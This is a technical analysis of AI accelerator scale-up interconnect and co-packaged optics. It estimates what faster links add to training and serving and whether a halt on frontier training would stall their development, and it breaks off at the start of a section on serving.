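# AI demand for scale-up interconnect and co-packaged optics, and what a halt on frontier training would do to it

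## Scale-up links, co-packaged optics and the claim to be judged

Scale-up interconnect is the set of short, very fast links that join AI accelerators so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Accelerators are chips for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The best-known scale-up link is NVIDIA's NVLink, which runs mainly over copper. Copper works over shorter distances as speeds rise, and the industry has started to put the parts that turn electrical signals into light inside the same package as a switch or accelerator chip. Engineers call this co-packaged optics (CPO).

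Almost all demand for scale-up links and co-packaged optics comes from AI clusters. This is the basis for an argument that if governments or AI companies halted frontier training, interconnect would lose the work that justifies its cost, and its improvement would stall before that of other AI hardware. Frontier training here means training runs that aim at models beyond the most capable existing ones. The objection is that companies also run finished models on these racks, and those models need the links too. Weighing the argument against the objection takes some knowledge of how a cluster works and how vendors calculate its speed.

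### Why one accelerator is not enough

A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have to be stored in fast memory next to the chip that uses them. A trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB at one byte each, or 500 GB at half a byte. Rubin, NVIDIA's newest accelerator, has up to 288 GB of this memory, so even the 500 GB version needs at least two accelerators. Training takes several times more memory because the system also stores gradients (the corrections that each training step computes) and the running averages used to adjust them.

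Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Fabric*, argue from the same starting point for a link design by the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems. They write that once a model no longer fits in one server, performance depends more on moving data than on raw arithmetic. They have a product to promote, but the memory problem is real. NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, a set of slides from August 2025, gives a rough history of how many GPUs it takes to run a finished model: one for models of up to about a billion parameters, up to eight for the larger ones that followed, and now up to 72. The increase to 72 came with large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or a piece of one) to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

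Builders join accelerators in two tiers. The inner tier is the scale-up domain, in which each accelerator can read and write the others' memory directly. The outer tier is the scale-out network, which uses Ethernet or InfiniBand (a standard from supercomputing) to join scale-up domains into a cluster. Data leaving a domain passes through a network card and one or more switches. The number of ports on a switch, its radix, limits how many devices it can join directly. Two layers of switches with *k* ports each can serve *k*²/2 ports at the edge without a bottleneck, so 512-port switches can serve 131,072. Every further layer adds cost, power consumption and delay.

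Signals usually travel over copper within a rack and over optical fibre between racks. Each end of the fibre has a pluggable transceiver, a replaceable module at the front of the device that converts electrical signals to light and back. Co-packaged optics (CPO) removes the module and does the conversion inside the chip package.

### Inside one rack: the Vera Rubin NVL72

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a useful system to examine because it is the company's current generation and customers already have it. NVIDIA announced on 17 November 2026 that the rack had shipped. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) describes a record debut for the platform. TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* names CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as operators with racks running.

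The 72 in the name is the number of accelerators in the scale-up domain. According to NVIDIA, the rack has 18 compute trays, each with four Rubin accelerators and two Vera processors, conventional CPUs that prepare data and direct the work. Nine switch trays each hold four NVLink switch chips. Behind the trays, a spine of four cartridges holds 5,000 copper cables, more than two miles in total, and the domain has no optical links.

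The 72 accelerators can act as one because of how they are wired. In the preceding generation, Blackwell, each accelerator had 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, and each switch chip had 72 ports, one for each accelerator, so any two accelerators were one switch apart. Vera Rubin keeps this all-to-all arrangement and doubles the quoted bandwidth per accelerator from 1.8 to 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s). The rack's total bandwidth is 260 TB/s, or 7.2 TB/s for each of its 36 switch chips, the same as for a Blackwell-generation switch chip. NVIDIA got the doubling by fitting twice as many switch chips into the rack.

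Each accelerator has 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) of network capacity for traffic that leaves the rack. The switch racks that connect one NVL72 to another can use NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 chip with CPO, while other parts of the platform keep sockets for pluggable transceivers. This system therefore uses copper for scale-up links and CPO in the scale-out network. NVIDIA plans later scale-up domains that span several racks and combine copper with optical links.

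### Both directions added together

Vendors of scale-up links usually quote bandwidth as the sum of both directions. The 3.6 TB/s per Rubin accelerator is such a sum, so an accelerator can send 1.8 TB/s while it receives 1.8 TB/s. NVIDIA labels the figure as bidirectional in its technical description, though not everywhere else, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) also labels it that way. Network engineers prefer to count in bits, which makes it 14.4 Tb/s each way.

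NVLink's 3.6 TB/s (28.8 Tb/s) counts both directions, while Ethernet speeds count only one. Measured in one direction, the ratio of NVLink bandwidth to the 1.6 Tb/s of scale-out capacity is 9 to 1, not 18 to 1. A gigabyte takes at least 0.56 milliseconds to cross from one accelerator to another over NVLink, and at least 5 milliseconds over the scale-out network.

| Link | Figure as the vendor gives it | One direction |
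|---|---|---|
| NVLink, Blackwell, per accelerator | 1.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s (7.2 Tb/s) |
| NVLink, Vera Rubin, per accelerator | 3.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s (14.4 Tb/s) |
| NVLink, Vera Rubin, whole rack | 260 TB/s | 130 TB/s |
| Scale-out, Vera Rubin, per accelerator | 1.6 Tb/s | 0.2 TB/s (1.6 Tb/s) |
| Scale-out, AMD Helios, per accelerator | 2.4 Tb/s | 0.3 TB/s (2.4 Tb/s) |
| Scale-out, AMD Helios, whole rack | 43 TB/s | 21.6 TB/s |

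The last two rows come from a brochure in which AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, mixes the conventions. Helios is AMD's rack of 72 accelerators. At 2.4 Tb/s each, they total 172.8 Tb/s, or 21.6 TB/s, so the 43 TB/s for the rack must count both directions, although the figure per accelerator counts one. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* gives 19.2 Tb/s per chip for the links of Google's TPU 8i without specifying the convention, so the figure could mean 2.4 TB/s each way or half that.

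Other labels can also mislead. For the Blackwell-generation rack, NVIDIA's slides give 130 TB/s for all-to-all traffic and 260 TB/s for all-reduce, an operation that sums data across all accelerators. The higher figure seems to include credit for additions that the switches perform, and it is not comparable with Vera Rubin's 260 TB/s. The same slides call the Vera Rubin rack "NVL144" because NVIDIA was then counting dies (separate pieces of silicon), and each Rubin package has two. The company now counts packages again and uses "NVL144" for a later rack with 144 packages.

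### Four ways to split a model

How much of this bandwidth a job uses depends on how its operators divide the work. Four methods are common, and large jobs combine them. Peng and colleagues list what each method sends, and the differences in volume and timing follow from how the methods work.

- Data parallelism gives each accelerator, or each group of them, a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. After every step the copies average their gradients through an all-reduce, so that all of them make the same correction. The volume is large, but the exchange happens once per step and can overlap with computation.
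- Tensor parallelism cuts the matrix multiplications inside a layer into pieces. Each accelerator computes a part, and the group has to combine the parts at every layer before the work can go on. There is little computation to hide the exchange behind.
- Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different accelerators. Each passes its activations (intermediate results) to the next, and in training the gradients travel back the same way. Traffic is modest and runs only between neighbours. The main cost is idle time while the pipeline fills and drains.
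- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models and puts different experts on different accelerators. At each expert layer the system sends every token's data to the accelerators that hold its experts and collects the results. Any accelerator may have to send to any other, in bursts that change from one batch to the next.

Data and pipeline parallelism work fairly well over the scale-out network, but tensor and expert parallelism do not, and NVIDIA cites the latter two as reasons for a scale-up fabric. Bandwidth drops sharply once a group outgrows the scale-up domain. An expert-parallel group of 72 GPUs fits inside an NVL72, but a group of 144 must send some of its traffic over links with a ninth of the bandwidth. NVIDIA says NVLink's switches can cut all-reduce traffic by up to 50% and tensor-parallel execution time by up to 20% by summing data in transit, though results depend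 on the model and on how operators split it.

Serving, also called inference, means running a trained model to answer requests. It uses the same methods but needs no gradients, so data-parallel copies have nothing to average. It has two phases. In prefill, the system reads the whole prompt and can process thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the accelerators have to read the parameters in use and the stored intermediate results for all earlier tokens (the KV cache), so memory speed is usually the limit.

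Serving benefits from scale-up links because decode can split its memory reads across accelerators. A Rubin accelerator reads its memory at up to 22 TB/s, so one pass through a full 288 GB takes 13 milliseconds. If the same data is spread over eight accelerators, each reads its eighth in 1.6 milliseconds. But they must exchange partial results at every layer, and those messages are often so small that delay matters more than bandwidth. Peng and colleagues make the same point about expert-parallel traffic and AI agents, where the link protocol's fixed delay recurs in every exchange and becomes the dominant factor.

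### A formula for the whole cluster

The useful computation that a cluster delivers per second is its effective performance, and a simple product describes it:

**effective cluster performance = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × availability**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak arithmetic that the chips achieve while a job is running. Availability is the fraction of time the job spends making progress that no later failure wipes out.

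One thousand NVL72 racks contain 72,000 accelerators. At a peak training speed of 35 petaflops (35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) each, their combined peak is 2,520 exaflops. At an illustrative 40% utilisation and 90% availability, they deliver 907 exaflops. Raising utilisation to 44% increases this to 998 exaflops, the same gain as adding 100 racks at 40% utilisation.

Links mainly affect utilisation, because an accelerator without data sits idle. They don't change a chip's peak speed. They also affect availability, because links and switches fail and a good fabric can route around the failure. Technicians can replace a switch tray in a Vera Rubin rack while the rack keeps working. NAND Research reports a target of more than 97% goodput, a measure close to availability, for TPU 8t, Google's current training chip. The target relies partly on automatic rerouting around faulty links, and measured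 goodput may be lower.

The effect on the number of chips is indirect, through power. In a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, power used by links is unavailable to accelerators. At 14.4 Tb/s, each picojoule per bit of link energy adds 14.4 watts per accelerator, or about a kilowatt per NVL72 rack.

The formula also helps avoid a common error in crediting the links, which is to compare one generation of chips with the next instead of comparing the same chips with faster and slower links. NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin trains a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of the GPUs that Blackwell needs. Rubin's peak training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, so if the statement holds for the same job in the same time, utilisation and availability together must have risen by about 14% (4 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.14). Memory and software account for part of that rise. The links may still have added more than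 14%, because if NVLink had stayed at its old speed, the arithmetic would have finished in less than a third of the time while the data took as long as before to arrive, and utilisation would probably have fallen.

### The rivals to NVLink

Google connects its TPUs with its own links. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two versions. TPU 8t, for training, connects 9,600 chips in a 3D torus (a grid whose edges wrap round), and TPU 8i, mainly for serving, connects up to 1,152 in a different layout. UALink is an open standard from an industry consortium. According to insideHPC's *UALink Consortium Releases Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Spec* (2025), its first version allows up to 1,024 accelerators at 200 Gb/s per lane. Products lag behind the standard. AMD's Helios matches the NVL72's specified 72 accelerators and 260 TB/s, but its first systems run UALink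 over Ethernet, according to Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, and Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet*. This also makes Helios a leading example of Ethernet-based scale-up, which reuses mature network technology but adds some delay. Accounts of its progress conflict. Rißka, in *Rack Helios startet*, reported on 23 July 2026 that the rack was finished and in production, whereas The Next Web puts engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027.

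### The claim

The claim to be judged is that recent gains in scale-up links and co-packaged optics depend on large training clusters, and so would be the first to stall under a halt on frontier training.

A reasonable threshold for a "stall" is a fall in the yearly rate of improvement to less than half its earlier trend. NVIDIA first shipped NVL72 racks, at 1.8 TB/s per accelerator, in 2024, and shipped racks at 3.6 TB/s in 2026. Doubling in two years is growth of about 41% a year, so NVLink bandwidth would stall if its growth fell below roughly 21%. This trend rests on only two data points. The size of the domain also did not grow over the same period, so a different measure could give a different result.

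Anyone who wants to accept or reject the claim has to answer these questions:

1. With the same chips, how much useful training does a cluster lose if its links are slower?
2. How much does serving lose, in prefill and in decode?
3. At what speed and distance does optics become worth its cost, and would serving alone reach that point?
4. Whose money pays for the next generation of links and optical parts?
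5. What happened to earlier interconnects when their main buyers changed?
6. What exactly does the halt forbid, and how much demand disappears with it?
7. How long would products already in development keep arriving, and would memory, chip manufacturing or some other part of the system stall sooner?

A halt could slow interconnect badly, and the claim would still be false if something else slowed down earlier.

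There are good reasons to take the claim seriously. Phones benefit from better transistors, so chip manufacturers would still have some reason to improve transistors if AI demand shrank, but phones have no use for a 14.4 Tb/s link. Frontier training also places the heaviest demands on interconnect. Gupta and Mugazambi say a single Google network can connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and a single training cluster more than a million. No request to a finished model needs nearly that many. In a synchronised training job, one slow link can hold up every other accelerator, so a poor network wastes more computing time as the cluster grows. NVIDIA also plans its systems on a yearly cycle, which is profitable only if customers keep buying the newest ones.

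The main objection is that serving now shapes link design in its own right. Google offers perhaps the best evidence, because it built a second network. In an 8 × 8 × 16 torus of 1,024 chips, a message may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach the farthest chip. Google's Boardfly layout for TPU 8i cuts this to seven, and the company reports up to 50% better latency for communication-intensive work. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says in ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) that the older layout favoured throughput and did not support low latency. NVIDIA has also added a rack for serving alone, the Groq 3 LPX, which joins 256 inference chips with direct copper links.

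One weakness in the evidence from Google is that Gupta and Mugazambi present TPU 8i as a chip for post-training as well as serving. Post-training refines a model after its main training run, often by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. A strict halt might forbid that too, so it could also remove some of the demand for "serving" hardware.

Performance figures give only limited evidence of how much a faster link is worth. Peng and colleagues report that Co-Fabric serves the DeepSeek R1 model 30% to 80% faster than an Ethernet-based link on 64 accelerators. This supports the view that serving benefits from better links, but the figure comes from the manufacturer and reveals little about the value of upgrading a link that is already fast. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that NVIDIA now sells the rack as a cheaper source of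 AI output, with roughly ten times more tokens per megawatt than its predecessor. This shows which customers NVIDIA is trying to attract, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because both racks have domains of 72 accelerators and the newer one also has five times the peak inference speed and nearly three times the memory bandwidth.

A halt on frontier training may also reduce demand for CPO more than demand for NVLink over copper. A deployed copy of a model can often fit inside one copper rack, whereas the CPO in NVIDIA's current platform connects racks to each other, and the largest training jobs depend most on those connections. But Google's serving pods already use another kind of optics inside a scale-up domain. Boardfly connects their groups of chips over fibre, through optical circuit switches.

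## How to measure what scale-up links add to training

The value of a scale-up link to training is the useful computation a cluster would lose with the same accelerators but a slower link. To measure this fairly, engineers would change the link, retune the software for it, keep everything else the same, and compare utilisation before and after. Few people can afford to run that test on a frontier cluster, so most of the evidence comes from calculations, simulations, and measured runs in which the chip, the memory and the software changed along with the link.

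### The cost of one exchange

Engineers commonly estimate the time to send a message as

**time = α + βn**

where α is the start-up delay, β is the time per byte (the inverse of bandwidth) and *n* is the number of bytes. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, call it the Hockney model and build their simulator on it. Small messages cost mostly α and large ones mostly βn.

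The all-reduce in tensor parallelism is a good example. In the common ring method, the chips pass pieces of data around a ring twice, first to add them up and then to hand out the sums. According to *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), each trip around a ring of *p* chips takes *p* − 1 steps, during which each chip sends (*p* − 1)/*p* of the data. In a full all-reduce of *V* bytes, each chip therefore sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *V* bytes.

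Suppose the batch has 8,192 tokens, each represented by 12,288 two-byte numbers (the model's width), for a total of 201 MB. Over eight chips, each chip sends 352 MB in 14 steps. This takes 0.39 ms at 900 GB/s, the one-way speed of Blackwell's NVLink, and 3.5 ms at 100 GB/s, the speed of an 800 Gb/s network card. Bernadskiy and colleagues put the delay at 100 to 250 nanoseconds on a scale-up network and 2 to 10 microseconds on a scale-out network. Over 14 steps, these delays add at most 0.0035 ms and 0.14 ms, so bandwidth determines almost all of the total time.

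Whether 0.39 ms is a long time depends on how much arithmetic comes between exchanges. The estimate below makes these assumptions:

- The layer is dense, meaning that every token uses all of it, and has 12 × width² parameters, or 1.8 billion.
- Each parameter costs two operations per token in the forward pass. Comparing tokens with one another in attention would add about 11% at most, and the estimate leaves it out.
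- Eight chips share the work, and each runs at a peak of 2.5 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic.

The last figure needs care because the published rating probably assumes sparsity, a mode that skips half of the multiplications and that training rarely uses. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives 360 petaflops for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, or 5 petaflops each. Without sparsity, that would be 2.5 petaflops, close to the 2.25 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists for the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip.

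On these assumptions a layer takes about 1.5 ms of arithmetic. Tensor parallelism needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass.

| One layer, forward pass | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at peak speed | 1.5 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Two all-reduces | 0.8 ms | 7.0 ms |
| Total without overlap | 2.3 ms | 8.5 ms |
| Share of time spent on arithmetic | 65% | 17% |

The slower link makes the layer take 3.8 times as long. If the chips reached only 60% of peak during arithmetic, the ratio would fall to 2.9, because the arithmetic would take longer and communication would make up a smaller share of the layer's time.

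By the same calculation, the gains shrink quickly as the link gets faster. Doubling the link's bandwidth again to 1,800 GB/s, with the same chips, makes the forward pass 1.21 times faster. The backward pass has twice the arithmetic and the same two all-reduces, so the two passes together run only about 15% faster. Even an infinitely fast link would make the forward pass only about 1.5 times faster than it is at 900 GB/s.

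These are rough numbers. Real links deliver less than their rated bandwidth, but good software can send some of the data while the chips compute, and NVLink's switches can do some of the adding. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model of this kind underestimated the time for a 256 MB all-reduce on eight H200 chips by 38.6%, because it ignores packets, queues and the link's protocol. If the 0.39 ms estimate is off by as much, the actual time is about 0.64 ms.

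### Which kinds of parallelism need a larger domain

The tensor-parallel group in the example has eight chips, so it fits in an ordinary eight-chip server. A 72-chip domain would not help it unless the operators also widened the group. Large domains matter much more for expert parallelism, whose groups are often larger.

NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, gives the volume of this traffic. If each chip holds *T* tokens of width *h*, sends each token to *K* experts and belongs to a group of *E* chips, it sends about *T* × *K* × *h* × (*E* − 1)/*E* numbers and gets a similar volume back. The volume hardly changes as the group grows, but once the group is larger than a domain of *D* chips, some of the traffic has to leave the fast links. If the experts are evenly spread, only *D*/*E* of it stays on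 them. A group of 64 keeps all of its traffic inside an NVL72, while on eight-chip servers seven eighths of the traffic has to leave the server.

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a realistic example. It has 61 layers and a width of about 7,000, and it sends each token to eight of 256 experts. With 4,096 tokens per chip, one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, each chip in a group of 64 exchanges about 680 MB at each layer. That takes 0.75 ms over scale-up links at 900 GB/s. If the 64 chips are in eight-chip servers, about 600 MB per chip has to cross the scale-out network, which takes 6 ms at 100 GB/s. The layer's forward arithmetic takes only about 2 ms at 2.5 petaflops, because each token uses only 37 billion of the model's parameters. A dense model of the same total size would have far more arithmetic to overlap with the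 traffic.

Operators can avoid some of this by keeping each expert group inside a server and cutting the model into more pipeline stages, but this adds idle time. NVIDIA advises keeping tensor and expert traffic inside the NVLink domain and using pipeline parallelism between domains. *LatentMoE* (2026), a study of more efficient expert models, likewise spreads experts over 64 GB200 chips in its calculations so that all of their traffic stays within one domain.

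Data parallelism has no similar need. In the dense example, each of the eight chips holds gradients for 226 million parameters per layer, or 453 MB at two bytes each. To average them across many copies of the model, each chip sends about 900 MB, which takes 9 ms at 100 GB/s, but it does this only once per training step. If each copy works through 16 batches of 8,192 tokens in a step, the arithmetic for that layer takes 71 ms, so the exchange adds 13% when none of it overlaps with the arithmetic. Pipeline parallelism needs even less. After more than 30 ms of work on a stage of perhaps 15 layers, each chip passes on an eighth of the 201 MB, which takes 0.25 ms.

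Simulated traffic shows the same order. *ChipLight* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters on 1,024 devices. Tensor parallelism generally produced the most traffic, followed by expert parallelism and context parallelism, which splits a long text across chips. Data and pipeline parallelism produced the least.

### Lightmatter's estimate

The study by Bernadskiy and colleagues is the most direct attempt to quantify what larger domains and faster links add to training. They all work for Lightmatter, which sells the optics in question. They simulated a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 trillion parameters on 32,768 accelerators of 8.5 petaflops each, with 1.6 Tb/s of Ethernet per chip outside the domain. One version of the cluster had electrical domains of 144 chips at 14.4 Tb/s per chip. The other used Lightmatter's optics, with domains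 of 512 chips at 32 Tb/s per chip.

The optical cluster trained 1.6 times faster than the electrical one with 32 large experts, of which each token used one, and 2.7 times faster with 256 smaller experts, of which each token used eight. When the electrical system also had domains of 512, the optical cluster's higher bandwidth alone made it 1.4 times faster with large experts and 1.3 times faster with small ones. Dividing the overall gains by these figures leaves a factor of 1.1 from domain size with large experts and 2.1 with small ones. In this performance model, large domains speed up training mainly when an AI model has many small experts and each token uses several of them.

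The layout used in the comparison favours the optical product. All versions of the model spread a full set of experts over 32 tensor-parallel groups of 16 chips, for a total of 512 chips, exactly one optical domain. The researchers kept this layout for the electrical cluster, where it extends beyond one domain and has to use Ethernet. A competent operator would look for a layout that fits the smaller domain, and one looks possible. Each of the eight pipeline stages holds about 590 billion parameters. Spread over 128 chips, at roughly 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, that comes to 73 GB per chip, well within the 288 GB of a Rubin accelerator, though intermediate results need memory too. The factor of 2.1 is therefore probably too high. This objection applies less to the factor of 1.3 to 1.4 for bandwidth.

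The two clusters also use link speeds from different years. The electrical domain has 14.4 Tb/s per chip, which is today's NVLink speed, whereas the researchers expect a chip to need 32 Tb/s around 2028. The comparison shows what would happen if electrical links stopped improving, which is relevant to a stall, but it doesn't show what optics would add to the best electrical link of 2028.

### The case for cheaper networks

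*Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues at MIT and Meta, 2023) reached a much lower estimate. It calculated the traffic of dense models with up to a trillion parameters and found that more than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data. Tensor parallelism accounted for over 75% of the data, and all of that traffic stayed inside eight-chip servers. Almost all traffic between servers ran between chips with the same position in their server, a set called a rail. The paper therefore proposed a network that connects each rail separately and leaves out the top layer of switches. It estimated that this cuts the cost of the scale-out network by 38% to 77% with no loss of speed for dense models.

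They also modelled different sizes of scale-up domain, and found that training time for a dense model with a trillion parameters levelled off once domains had more than 32 chips. Quadrupling the scale-up bandwidth from 2.4 to 9.6 Tb/s improved training time by only 8% with domains of eight chips and 13% with domains of 256. For a smaller model, with 146 billion parameters, domains of eight cut training time by 43% compared with no domain, and going from eight to 256 cut it by a further 31%. Small models gain more because traffic grows in proportion to the width of the model, while arithmetic grows with the square of the width.

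Rail-only is weaker evidence about today's models, most of which use a mixture of experts. When these models send a message to a different rail, it first crosses the scale-up domain and then takes the destination's rail. Wang and colleagues calculate that this detour slows the all-to-all exchange by 8% to 11%, but their example, a base model of 1.3 billion parameters with 128 experts added, is far smaller than today's largest models. The detour adds so little time only because the scale-up links are fast, so removing scale-out switches makes the cluster more dependent on NVLink or a similar link.

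The same is true of RailX. Feng and colleagues place chips in small grids with short, fast links and join the grids through optical circuit switches, which redirect light without reading the data. The connections between grids form rings that pass through the grids in different orders, so every grid can link directly to every other. They estimate that the network costs less than a tenth as much as a conventional tree of switches per unit of all-reduce bandwidth. But they assume 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth for each chip, and they price a network for about 200,000 such chips at $1.3 billion. The paper argues against expensive packet switches, and its design would increase demand for optical links.

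Much of the gap between the Lightmatter and Rail-only estimates comes from the different chips they assume. A useful way to compare chips is by how many bytes each can send over its scale-up link per thousand operations.

| Chip or model | One-way bandwidth | 16-bit peak | Bytes per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.45 TB/s | 0.99 petaflops | 0.46 |
| H800 | 0.2 TB/s | about 0.99 petaflops | 0.20 |
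| B200 | 0.9 TB/s | 2.25 petaflops | 0.40 |
| Lightmatter's electrical case | 1.8 TB/s | 8.5 petaflops | 0.21 |
| Lightmatter's optical case | 4.0 TB/s | 8.5 petaflops | 0.47 |

Wang and colleagues tested H100 chips with 0.3 to 1.2 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth, or about 0.3 to 1.2 bytes per thousand operations. Lightmatter's electrical cluster has a ratio below that range, and its optical cluster only restores the ratio that NVIDIA's customers have had since the H100. Faster links look most valuable when bandwidth is low relative to compute.

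### How DeepSeek worked around a slower link

The H800 row describes a real case of that kind. NVIDIA sold this version of the H100 in China with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions, to comply with export rules. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of them, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company adapted. DeepSeek's software could use about 160 of the 200 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction. Each chip also had a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) InfiniBand card, which delivered about 40 GB/s.

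DeepSeek's first decision was to train without tensor parallelism. With it, the dense layer from the earlier example would need 3.8 ms for its forward arithmetic on eight H800s at peak speed and another 3.5 ms for its two all-reduces, so the chips would spend almost half their time waiting. DeepSeek instead used 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It also had to reduce memory use to fit the model without tensor parallelism.

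This left the expert traffic, most of which had to cross InfiniBand. A scheduling method called DualPipe overlaps this traffic with computation, so that one batch computes while another's data is in transit. DeepSeek also changed the model to limit how many servers each token is sent to. Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, requiring eight transmissions over InfiniBand. DeepSeek divided the 256 experts into eight groups, one per server, and restricted each token to experts in at most four groups. A token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink forwards copies to the right chips inside, which cuts the worst case from eight transmissions to four. Sending the outgoing data in 8-bit rather than 16-bit format halves its volume again.

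This approach had drawbacks. During training, communication took up to 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800, or 15%, away from arithmetic. The routing rule forbids some combinations of experts, and the code that coordinates two networks of different speeds is complicated. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers for dedicated communication hardware and a single system for scale-up and scale-out traffic, which suggests that they would prefer not to use this approach again.

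DeepSeek-V3 shows that a skilled team can train a leading model with less than half the usual NVLink bandwidth, which suggests that limiting links might not be enough to enforce a halt. It doesn't show how much faster the same run would have gone on H100s. Each NVLink domain still had eight GPUs, as in ordinary H100 servers. Because DeepSeek's expert groups spanned eight servers, InfiniBand was a tighter limit than NVLink, and the case is better evidence about the value of bandwidth inside a small domain than about the value of a large domain.

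### Separating the link from the chip

A new generation usually brings a faster chip and a faster link together. Between the H100 and the B200, peak 16-bit speed rose by a factor of 2.3 and NVLink bandwidth doubled. The dense layer from the first example, again on eight chips and without overlap, shows how the two combine:

| Forward pass of one layer | H100's link | B200's link |
|---|---|---|
| H100's arithmetic | 5.3 ms | 4.5 ms |
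| B200's arithmetic | 3.2 ms | 2.4 ms |

The new system is 2.2 times as fast as the old one, but NVLink accounts for only part of that. The faster link makes the layer 1.17 times as fast on the old chip and 1.32 times as fast on the new one, because the new chip would spend a larger share of its time waiting on the slower link. The second figure is the relevant one for estimating how much speed would be lost if links stopped improving. If a later chip doubled the B200's arithmetic speed but kept its link, the layer would take 1.6 ms, half of it spent on communication, and the cluster would be only 1.5 times as fast.

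A badly tuned baseline can also inflate the measured benefit of a link. NVIDIA's engineers report that when a 64-chip expert group spans eight H100 servers, communication between servers would take nearly 50% of each training step with standard software. Compared with that baseline, an NVL72 could appear to nearly double training speed, since it removes most of that time. But H100 users can install DeepEP, DeepSeek's published communication library, and overlap the remaining traffic with arithmetic. The gain from the larger domain is the speedup over H100s tuned this way.

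Overlapping communication with arithmetic takes extra memory for the data in transit, and the two compete for the same chip's resources. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, a report from the Allen Institute for AI, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that overlap can lengthen the arithmetic by more than the communication time it hides. A fair baseline uses whatever works best on the slower system, even if that means no overlap.

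### What measured training runs show

In NVIDIA's published measurements on DeepSeek-V3, its software achieved 1,048 teraflops per chip on 256 GB200s in NVL72 racks and 368 on 1,024 H100s in eight-chip servers, a ratio of 2.85. NVIDIA tuned both systems, so this is a much better baseline than default software. But the GB200's peak speed is about 2.3 to 2.5 times the H100's, depending on the rating, so its utilisation was 13% to 25% higher.

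Several other differences contributed to this rise. The GB200 has 192 GB of memory against the H100's 80 GB, so the engineers could use four pipeline stages instead of eight and recompute fewer intermediate results. The number formats and cluster sizes also differed. However, the links may have contributed more than 25%, because utilisation would probably have fallen if the much faster chips had kept the H100's small domains and slow connections between servers. NVIDIA says that once the expert traffic fitted inside the NVL72, the main bottleneck moved to the CPUs, which could not issue instructions to the GPUs fast enough. A faster NVLink would have done little for that system until engineers fixed the software.

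Comparing nearly identical chips avoids the largest of these problems. Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute trained a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on B300 chips in eight-chip servers and reached 858 teraflops of useful work per chip. NVIDIA reports 1,233, or 44% more, for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, which is the same generation in NVL72 racks. However, the Allen Institute's model had to recompute intermediate results in every layer to save memory, and in a separate test this reduced the institute's training speed by about a fifth. Without that loss, its 858 would be about 1,070 and the gap would shrink to 15%. The models, software and number of chips also differ, so neither percentage measures the effect of the link alone. Larger memory or a better recomputation policy could close some of the gap, and a model with more demanding expert traffic could widen it.

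The measured runs suggest that for a well-tuned mixture-of-experts run on current chips, a domain of 72 chips instead of eight adds tens of per cent to useful training rather than doubling it. The gain would be smaller for a large dense model. It would grow if chips became faster while the links stayed the same. DeepSeek had to design its models around the limits of small domains, and the gain might also grow if developers stopped doing so.

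MLPerf Training is a good source for a tighter estimate. In this industry benchmark, companies train a set model to a set quality as fast as they can, so they have every reason to tune their systems. The most useful comparison is between results that use the same generation and number of chips, one in NVL72 racks and the other in eight-chip servers. Even then, the two versions of the chip may differ in power limits and memory, and the model may not use experts. A dense model that fits comfortably on eight-chip servers would make the larger domain look almost useless.

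## How to measure what scale-up links add to serving

The fair test for serving is the same as for training, but the result is harder to express because a serving system needs both fast answers for each user and high total output, and it can trade one for the other. The same link can add almost nothing to total output at one speed per user and double it at another.

### Where chips wait for each other

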